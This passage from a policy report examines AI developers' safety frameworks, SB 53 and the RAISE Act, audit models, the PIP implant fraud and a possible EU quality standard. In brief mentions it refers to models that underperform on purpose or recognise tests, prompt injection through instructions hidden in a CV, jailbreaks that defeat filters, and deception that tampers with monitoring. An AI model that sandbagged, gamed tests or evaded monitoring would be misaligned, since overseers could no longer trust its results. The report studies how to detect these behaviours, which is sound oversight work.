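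Such scores depend on the criteria chosen, and a short document can score low even if the company's practice is good. But *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found similar gaps. It compared five frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with standards such as ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices.

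The memo's main criticism is that companies often do not explain their thresholds. A risk management standard requires an organisation to define risk, justify its limits and connect test results to severity and likelihood. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a "High" level in biology is as dangerous as a "High" level in cybersecurity. Most frameworks are also vague about whether the people responsible have enough staff and money.

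Ziosi and colleagues also find weaknesses in the standards, which are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are reviewed by ISO only every five years. The frameworks introduced capability thresholds. General standards such as ISO 31000 do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and risk management standards rarely include testing by outsiders, but some frameworks include both. The memo recommends combining the standards with the frameworks.

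It deliberately leaves out standards for whole management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001, because risk management is only one part of them. It is therefore relevant mainly to point (g) of Article 17. It does not examine whether the frameworks have anything like design control, supplier checks or corrective action for ordinary faults.

Some frameworks have improved since the memo. Anthropic must now explain in its Risk Reports how it chose which threats to assess, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk.

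### Companies that write and judge their own rules

A developer with its own safety framework sets the threshold, usually runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules afterwards. In a quality management system, at least some requirements come from customers or the law, and the company cannot relax those on its own.

Anthropic changed a testing deadline in its own safety policy after missing it. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways in which its first-year review found it had fallen short by October 2024. It ran one set of tests three days later than the three-month interval allowed, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company then clarified the interval and extended it to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests of lower quality.

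A quality manager would call the late tests a nonconformity and would accept that a bad requirement can cause one, in which case changing the requirement is a legitimate corrective action. But the company that missed the deadline also diagnosed the problem and chose the more convenient rule, and no outsider had to agree. It deserves some credit for publishing the lapses, which probably nobody else would have discovered.

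Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed it. The new wording excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so if it changed the wording to avoid that conclusion, the delay was short.

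The usual reply to this criticism is that developers have to revise their rules because the science is young. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not require them. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. If a law had made the 2023 version permanent, developers might now be spending a lot of effort on the wrong tests.

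This is a good reason to let thresholds and tests change, but a weaker one for letting the company alone decide the changes. Medicines regulators also revise their guidelines, but a firm awaiting approval does not sign off on the revisions. A developer could also fix the rules for each model before testing starts and apply any changes only to the next model, which would remove much of the suspicion.

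Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. According to its policy, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make most of these decisions. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), has since called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

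### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states require safety frameworks by law. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks.

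The developer has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses them
- its safeguards, and how it uses outsiders to assess them
- how it protects the weights of its models
- how it responds to critical safety incidents
- how it takes account of national and international standards.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

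The law does not specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be, so a developer could comply with an undemanding framework. However, a company that breaks a promise in its published framework now risks a penalty. This makes the framework more like the written procedures of a quality management system, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Some developers have written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A promise that appears only in a developer's voluntary framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

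One advantage of the legal documents is that they cover some quality management subjects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on who is responsible for what, how staff detect and investigate incidents, and how the company changes and assesses the framework itself, and most of these subjects would also appear in the pump maker's manual.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law, and requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

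Congress could still override both laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. He doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

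## Does a certified management system make products safer?

California's law requires developers to write down their safety procedures and follow them. Manufacturers have worked that way for decades, often with a certificate from an outside auditor. Studies of certified firms suggest that critics have long overstated their complaint that this produces paperwork instead of safety. But the studies measure averages over many firms, and a certificate is weak evidence that any particular product is safe.

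### What a certificate means

To certify the pump maker, an auditor from a certification body would check the company's procedures against the standard and its records against those procedures. The certificate typically lasts three years, with periodic surveillance audits, according to *Medical Devices*, a web page about the services of ABS Group, a certification body.

The auditor may ask how the company chose its 5% limit, but would not normally run a pump into a beaker to check that it stays within that limit. A certificate therefore means that the procedures cover what the standard requires and that staff seemed to be following them. It does not rule out a badly chosen limit or false records.

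Even when the records are honest, the auditor checks only a sample of them. If 1 in 50 calibration records is faulty, an auditor who checks 40 at random has a 45% chance of finding none of the faulty ones (0.98^40).

### Evidence from other industries

Organisations had adopted the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001, at more than 560,000 locations when Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch studied its financial effects. They report that some people credit the standards with gains in quality and productivity, while others think the standards are too generic to improve anything and that a certificate is mainly a signal of good management.

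Certification may improve how firms perform, and careful firms may also be more likely to seek it. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can't separate these two effects, because careful firms would do better even if the standard changed nothing.

The best evidence on safety comes from a standard for workplaces, not products. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American sites certified to OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety management standard, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and official injury data. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, so selection explains part of the difference between certified and uncertified sites. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the study matched certified sites with similar uncertified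 ones and compared how each group changed over time.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Suppose certified and uncertified sites each start with 10 cases of injury or illness a year, and the uncertified sites later have 9. A 20% effect means the certified sites have 7.2 rather than 9. The estimate excludes the drop from 10 to 9 because it would probably have happened without certification.

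This is a substantial effect for a standard that only requires processes and procedures, and it is evidence against the view that management systems are just paperwork. However, if a site hired a better manager who both sought the certificate and fixed the dangerous machines, the manager's improvements would appear under the study's method as an effect of the certificate.

The evidence on safety is thinner for ISO 9001 itself. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters in California with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Their worker injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of those injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not meant to protect workers, so a small effect is unsurprising.

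Neither study measured harm to customers, which is harder to reduce with the same methods. A manufacturer knows when its own workers are injured and bears some of the cost, so it learns quickly when a procedure isn't working. But if a faulty pump injures someone in a hospital, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

Certification should first affect process compliance, meaning whether a plant follows the processes it is supposed to. Compliance is only a first step towards safer products, but Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) argue in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* that it is the performance the standard directly targets.

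Evidence of this kind barely exists for AI. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of ways to hold someone accountable for what language models do, including organisational governance and documentation. It found that researchers had argued for most of these mechanisms without measuring their effects. A matched study of frontier developers may never be possible, because there are too few of them to form two comparable groups.

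### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants from 1991 to 2010. It had a certified quality management system, and it secretly filled implants with an unapproved silicone gel.

#### How the checks worked

Under the EU rules of the time, the maker of a high-risk medical device chose a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products before they go on sale. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), by Afssaps, then the French regulator for health products, explains that the notified body reviewed the design file and audited the maker's quality system, generally once a year. The maker had to declare any change to the product in advance, including to its raw materials. The notified body had to send its audit reports to the regulator only if asked.

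PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. When Australia's regulator, the TGA, audited the factory in November 2003, PIP held certificates to ISO 9001 and to EN 46001, a European quality standard for medical devices, according to the TGA's *Conformity Assessment Audit*.

PIP's design file named a gel from the supplier NuSil, but the company filled many implants with its own gel. SCENIHR, an EU scientific committee, found that much of this was lower-quality, industrial-grade silicone. Its composition varied so much that Afssaps concluded each batch seemed unique.

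The annual audits did not uncover this. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), PIP showed its auditors a complete set of documents for the declared gel, including batch records and production instructions, and hid every sign of the other materials. TÜV Rheinland has an interest in this account because thousands of women have sued it. But it also says that it never tested the implants, since the rules required it to certify the quality system.

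#### How the fraud came out

Surgeons were the first to notice the problem, reporting 5 ruptured PIP implants to Afssaps in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. One surgeon in Marseille, whose patient's implant ruptured after eight months, asked PIP to recall the batch. The surgeon also emailed Afssaps in November 2008 about poor quality in two brands of implant, and wrote again in October 2009. Afssaps replied in March 2010.

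The rupture statistics were not alarming at the time. By the end of 2009, surgeons had reported ruptures in 0.11% of the PIP silicone implants sold in France, compared with 0.12% for one competitor. PIP had reported about 370 more, which would have raised its rate to 0.61%, but Afssaps excluded these because it thought PIP reported more of its ruptures than other makers did. After the scandal broke, surgeons told Afssaps of another 85 ruptures from 2009 or earlier that they had not reported, enough to double the 0.11% rate.

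A tip-off changed matters in November 2009, when an expert who advised Afssaps forwarded photographs of containers that held a raw material other than NuSil's, one of them labelled with PIP's name and town. Inspectors visited the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found that the gel in the implants was not the declared one. Afssaps banned the sale and use of the implants on 29 March. By then, more than 400,000 women around the world may have received PIP implants, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013). A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, notably for fraud against TÜV Rheinland.

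#### Who should have noticed

Courts have disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility. A French court held it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it two years later, after TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). France's highest court then ordered a retrial (Hielard and Taix, 2018). German courts have dismissed every claim.

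According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine a maker's business records. If that was the law, an auditor could meet every legal requirement and still miss a fraud that the purchase ledger might have revealed.

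Testing the implants would probably have revealed the wrong gel. Inspecting finished products works well when many of them share a fault, though it is likely to miss a fault in one product out of a thousand. If half of PIP's implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.5^5). The auditors would have had to choose the implants themselves, preferably during an unannounced visit or from a hospital's stock.

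EU law has changed accordingly. The 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years, and to test a sample of devices when they do.

PIP committed fraud, so its case is not a fair measure of what certification does for an honest company. Between 2010 and 2013, French inspectors visited the other makers of silicone implants and had laboratories test implants collected on site. They found no nonconformity that would put patients at risk, according to ANSM (2014), the agency that replaced Afssaps. Most certified companies in the industry were apparently not hiding anything similar, but it took product tests to establish that.

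### Certificates in the AI industry

Frontier developers also publish certificates. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI and Anthropic list theirs on web pages for customers called trust centres. Gomez and colleagues class these as security certifications, such as ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over its customers' data. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers how the whole company is governed or whether it complies with its own safety framework.

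A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant, because that standard is about managing AI. But a customer who sees one on a company's trust centre still has to check what it covers, because the company decides which of its activities belong to the management system. It could include the department that sells access to its models and leave out the researchers who train them. The scope statement on the certificate should show which activities are included. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists which of the standard's controls the company uses and why it leaves out the rest.

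Even when the scope is broad, the auditor assesses the management system, not the models. The company sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, so the auditor can check that it has a process for assessing dangerous capabilities and follows it. A certification audit does not include tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

A certificate also lasts three years. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer could release ten models in that time. Procedures change more slowly than models and surveillance audits continue throughout, which makes this less of a problem. Still, the certificate cannot be evidence about a model that did not exist when the auditor visited.

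### An internal audit function

A developer could get closer scrutiny from internal auditors. An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies commonly have one. Such a team could give the board the assurance that the Code's safety chapter requires, and Gomez and colleagues describe how it would work at a frontier developer.

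They divide the work into three layers, which a filter against dangerous requests can illustrate:

- At the level of the model, auditors would check whether the filter still blocks such requests when a skilled person tries to get past it.
- At the level of the system, they would check whether the logs record an attempt, whether an alert goes out, and whether anyone acts on it.
- At the level of governance, they would check who approved the release, and whether that person had seen the results for the filter.

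Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers got in through a known flaw it had not patched.

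#### What the auditors would see

The board's level of assurance depends on the evidence auditors can see. Auditors who see only organisation charts and board minutes can describe how the company intends to manage a risk. Written procedures and system documentation let them judge whether a control is well designed. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff use the control, and logs, evaluation results and sometimes the model's weights to test it themselves.

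Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence, from limited assurance. Under professional standards, auditors who cannot get enough evidence may offer only limited assurance and should explain how the gaps affect their conclusions. A board that accepts a report based on documents alone is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was when it audited PIP.

Giving auditors more access raises the security risk, since each auditor who can reach the weights could leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitoring of auditors' sessions. In one such arrangement, OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo Research read a limited number of its models' private reasoning traces for a limited time.

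#### Who would do it, and how often

The company could employ all its auditors, hire a firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, while the specialists add expertise and make the findings more credible.

The professional norm is to audit high-risk areas every year. That would suit governance, but a yearly check on a model's safeguards could be months out of date when the board reads it. Gomez and colleagues would add short reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after unexpected events, and automated checks where practical. They would reserve more frequent full audits for the highest risks, because safety staff have to spend time answering the auditors' questions.

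Internal auditors are well placed to find honest lapses, such as the calibration spreadsheet that nobody maintained, because they know the company and can check later whether a correction has lasted. They offer much less protection against dishonest leaders. According to TÜV Rheinland, the fraud at PIP ran through every level and department, and the company's founder was in charge. An internal auditor there would have reported to the people responsible for the fraud.

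### Outside audits with access to secrets

Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders audit frontier developers using confidential information. The auditors would verify what a company claims about safety and security, and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditors see and how far they have to trust the company:

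| Level and duration | What the auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in the documentation | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
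| 2: months | Some of the models' internals; samples of training logs; full safety documentation; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3: several years | All models in full; internal messages about safety; anything else they ask for | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
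| 4: continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at level 1 mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They could report, for example, that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 they could also report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for that model.

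On this scale, auditors could not count on catching a fraud like PIP's below level 3, but level 2 includes one check whose equivalent for implants would have caught PIP. The auditors compare the model they examined with the one the company supplies to customers, by looking for statistical patterns in the answers. They could do this through an ordinary customer account without telling the company, much as a laboratory could have bought implants from a hospital. The check would reveal a substituted model, but not a more dangerous one that the company uses only internally.

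Brundage and colleagues warn about that second possibility. A developer has many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers, so an auditor who examines only the best-known product may wrongly conclude that the whole company is safe. An auditor could make the same mistake about security if a company protects its public service well but leaves the computers that store its weights exposed. The proposal therefore makes the company, rather than the model, the main subject of the audit. A quality management audit also focuses on the company, but under this proposal the auditors would test the products as well.

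#### What is feasible

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. METR's more recent employee-level access at Anthropic provides some of what level 2 calls for.

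By their very rough estimate, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The smallest developers that must publish a framework in California have revenue of about $500 million, so a level 2 audit might cost them 0.2% of a year's revenue. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for them. It may be harder to find enough people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and to persuade companies to share their secrets with auditors.

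Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as PIP did, and an auditor who depends on a few rich clients has a reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

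## What would a quality standard for model developers have to contain?

An auditor needs written criteria, and no European standard provides them for developers of general-purpose models. The EU could apply EN 18286 to these developers, commission a separate standard, keep the Code and have auditors check the processes developers use to follow it, or wait until researchers have better ways of testing models. It could also combine some of these options.

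### Applying EN 18286 as it stands

The best argument for this option is that the standard already exists. A developer could start using it now, and one that also sells a high-risk product could run a single quality management system for both its models and that product.

Customers could also spread the standard by requiring it in their contracts. Clause 9.2.4 of CEN-CENELEC's draft recommends that a provider tell its suppliers what it expects of their quality management systems and vulnerability disclosure. The Lyon firm is too small to insist on such terms, but a large bank might get them.

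The standard would leave little to check at a model developer, because its essential requirements are those for high-risk systems. A company that supplied only a model could approve its documents, train its staff and review its procedures every year without having any requirements for how the model behaves. If it wrote its own requirements, under clause 8.3 it would have to derive them from an intended purpose, which the model doesn't have.

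The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for a similar reason. It found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act, so it requested a new standard. The new standard, EN 18286, is an equally poor match for model providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55.

No organisation appears to defend this option publicly. The closest statement is in BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), which says the standard "can help any organization" to manage risk. But this is a general remark about AI systems, in a launch announcement from a body that sells the standard.

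### Writing a separate harmonised standard

A separate standard could start from the duties that apply to models. Article 40 of the Act allows for one, and developers that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity that the Code cannot give. The standard could also cover everyday matters that the Code leaves out, such as warning the Lyon firm before an update.

Several groups want something similar. Pouget and Zuhdi recommended a standard set of information that developers of general-purpose models should give downstream companies, and guidance to help those companies evaluate the models. Ziosi and colleagues want standards for managing frontier risks. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that "no external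 standard stood in the way". ARI wants a US federal law, but its argument applies equally well in Europe.

Some developers also support standards. OpenAI proposed international ones in September 2026, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). But nobody in this group has specifically asked for a European quality management standard.

The main objection is that such a standard would have to be very detailed. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that requirements in European standards should be "objectively verifiable", and give the example of the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions like HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, who should carry them out, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed. A comparable specification for checking that a model does not help anyone make a nerve agent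 would have to set the prompts, the testers' skills and the time they get, and it could be out of date as soon as someone published a new jailbreak.

### Keeping the Code and auditing the processes behind it

This option keeps rules that already suit frontier models and adds a check on whether developers follow them. An auditor could find out, for example, whether the executive responsible for monitoring risk had seen the test results before a release, or whether a developer had done its yearly review.

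Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside audits, and Gomez and colleagues, who propose internal ones, come closest to defending it, although neither group designed its audits specifically for the Code. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for laws that require audits.

Some of the necessary standards exist. In 2025, ISO and the IEC, which sets international standards for electrical technology, published requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. They are also preparing guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

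But the Code often requires whatever is "appropriate", and two competent auditors could disagree about what that means. Auditors could instead check a developer against the procedures it wrote to comply with the Code, and leave the AI Office to judge whether those procedures are good enough. They would then catch late tests and missing approvals, but not a threshold that was too high from the start. This option would also do little about ordinary faults, because the safety chapter covers only systemic risk.

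### Waiting until evaluation methods settle

A premature standard could give legal protection to bad tests. If researchers showed that a test in a cited standard was easy to pass for the wrong reasons, authorities would still have to presume that developers who used the standard complied. That presumption would last until someone rebutted it or the Commission withdrew the citation. A 2024 review by Pouget and Zuhdi cites a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that rated the maturity and detail of eight promising AI standards as middling or poor.

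The Commission is also delaying standards for general-purpose models, but its reason is that it wants to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The British government's approach is similar. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute does not want to mandate requirements, but it is not arguing for delay either, because it thinks rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. Nobody appears to argue that all work on standards should stop until evaluation methods settle.

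It would be hard to know when that point had arrived, because each more capable model needs new tests. Much of quality management also doesn't depend on those tests. For example, a developer can keep an approved copy of its system prompt and check the live prompt against it without knowing how to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

### How long a standard takes

Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update. EN 18286, the quickest of its set, took three years and five months from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal.

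If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work went equally fast, the citation would come in June 2030. Gomez and colleagues give an average of one major release every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release about 11 models before the citation and about 16 more before an update five years later.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures of October 2025 for finishing standards faster. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. If it did, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so the standard could come into use with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

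Adding people to a standards committee would not necessarily speed up its work. About 200 people registered for a November 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, where European Commission officials blamed delays to its standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation). The shortage would probably be worse for frontier models, because many of the people who understand them best work for the companies that the standard would cover.

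The Code is quicker to write. Its drafters started in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code but sets no interval for them. Some of the Code's requirements become stricter as best practice improves, without any change to the text. Developers' own documents change faster still. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026.

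Slow updates do little harm to rules that don't depend on the technology. Manufacturers used the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 for eleven years, and a rule that someone must approve a document before it is used made as much sense at the end as at the beginning. Tests of frontier models, however, can go out of date within months.

A standard could therefore contain the stable procedures and leave the tests to technical reports, which Pouget and Zuhdi suggest as a quicker option. For example, the standard might require a developer to set its limits before testing a model's hacking ability, and a technical report revised every six months would describe suitable tests. But following a technical report gives no presumption of conformity. A standard without the tests might also be too vague for the Commission to cite, or might protect a developer that set its limits before testing but set them badly.

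### Existing attempts

#### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have already written much of what a standard would need on risk. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapt two general guides to the developers of large models. One is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the other is ISO/IEC 23894. As a minimum, they expect a developer to:

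- decide at each major stage whether to go ahead
- set limits on the risk it will tolerate
- have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses
- keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet
- tell downstream developers, regulators and others about the risks it has found.

Under the profile, the developer identifies the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of its model instead of relying on one intended purpose. This list will never be complete, but it gives the developer something to test.

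Barrett and colleagues also suggest dividing the work so that a company takes on a task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or substantially more than the others in the chain. The model's developer would then test how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a CV, and the Lyon firm would test whether its shortlists for warehouse jobs are fair.

The profile covers some everyday faults that the Code may miss. It lists correlated bias, where many products share the same unfairness because they run on the same model, as one of the factors that could make harm severe. The drop in the Lyon firm's recommendations for women would count as correlated bias if thousands of other recruitment tools had it too. But the profile is voluntary guidance, and following it has no legal effect.

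*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden later. Developers would then work in an order closer to design control, with at least some requirements in place before the model exists.

#### Formal standards projects

The main attempt at a formal standard for frontier developers is American. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people in June to join a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The standards developer INCITS runs the project with support from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI companies. The invitation's examples of these risks are advanced cybersecurity and biological threats, so the framework will probably leave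 out unfair CV scores and bad translations, as the Code's safety chapter does. The text could reach Europe if ISO took it up first, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards.

In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum also welcomed NIST's plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Forum issued five technical reports of its own between April 2025 and February 2026, on subjects such as capability assessments and outside evaluators. These reports did not need the agreement of consumer groups or national standards bodies, which makes them quicker to produce than formal standards but gives them less authority.

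SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is developing standards for generative AI, which includes most general-purpose models. Portail Qualité lists projects on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output, and a series on testing AI. Singapore has proposed a part of that series, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would standardise benchmarks and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave (IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026)). This could help with the reproducible test plans that clause 8.4 requires.

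A proposal for an ISO/IEC standard on the risks of generative AI, available on the website of the Indian standards body BIS, addresses the Lyon firm's problem more directly. It points out that no standard defines what each company in the chain is responsible for, and that it is inefficient to hold a company responsible for a stage whose risks it cannot control.

JTC 21 had 35 standards in development in July 2026. None of the major ones that Portail Qualité lists is specifically for general-purpose models.

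American developers have also made joint promises. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary document, released in October by the White House and some leading AI companies, that is meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves governance questions unanswered.

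### What to keep from the draft

A standard for model developers would need several things that the draft lacks. The Code already has rules on protecting a model's weights, forecasting its abilities, using outside evaluators and stopping development. The standard would also need a new rule requiring developers to tell downstream providers about updates and known defects.

Ziosi and colleagues also suggest that developers specify in advance what a test result can lead to, such as stronger safeguards or no release. They recommend assessing risk both before and after adding safeguards, and linking thresholds to probability and severity. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Frontier developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, without figures.

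The table sorts the clauses of CEN-CENELEC's draft by how they would have to change for a company that supplies only a general-purpose model. Clauses marked "Unchanged" would still need to say "model" wherever the draft says "AI system".

| Clause of the draft | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General duties | Unchanged | Any developer can run and improve a quality management system |
| 4.5 Documented information | Unchanged | Approval and version control don't depend on what the model is for |
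| 5.1–5.2 Management and quality policy | Unchanged | Managers have the same duties whatever the product |
| 6 Planning | Unchanged | A developer can set verifiable goals, for example for its filters |
| 7.1 Resources | Unchanged | Every developer needs enough people, skills and time |
| 8.2 Life cycle | Unchanged | The developer defines its own stages, which can include training |
| 8.5 Data management | Unchanged | Collecting, labelling and storing data need the same controls |
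| 9.2 Supply chain | Unchanged | It already covers companies that label data or run tests |
| 9.6 Nonconformities | Unchanged | The steps work, though retraining may leave a cause unresolved |
| 10.1, 10.3–10.4 Effectiveness and improvement | Unchanged | These are mainly about the quality management system itself |
| 4.2–4.4 Requirements, scope and strategy | Rewrite | Articles 53 and 55 would replace the requirements for high-risk systems |
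| 5.3 Roles | Rewrite | Whoever approves risk controls should be independent of product development |
| 7.2 Competence | Rewrite | It ties the skills that staff need to the intended purpose |
| 7.3 Communication | Rewrite | It should name the AI Office and downstream providers |
| 8.1 Risk management | Rewrite | Limits have to come from the model's abilities and likely misuse |
| 8.3.2 Requirements and specifications | Rewrite | Rules on behaviour, ranked by priority, would replace targets for one use |
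| 8.4.1 Verification | Rewrite | It needs open-ended tests and a check for models that recognise tests |
| 8.6 Environmental sustainability | Rewrite | Training uses energy whatever people later do with the model |
| 8.7 Product documentation | Rewrite | Downstream providers need test results and known limitations |
| 9.1 Deployment and operation | Rewrite | A version has to include the prompt, tools and settings |
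| 9.3.2–9.3.4 Review of changes | Rewrite | The developer should compare each version with a fixed baseline |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | Rewrite | The developer needs information from products it cannot observe |
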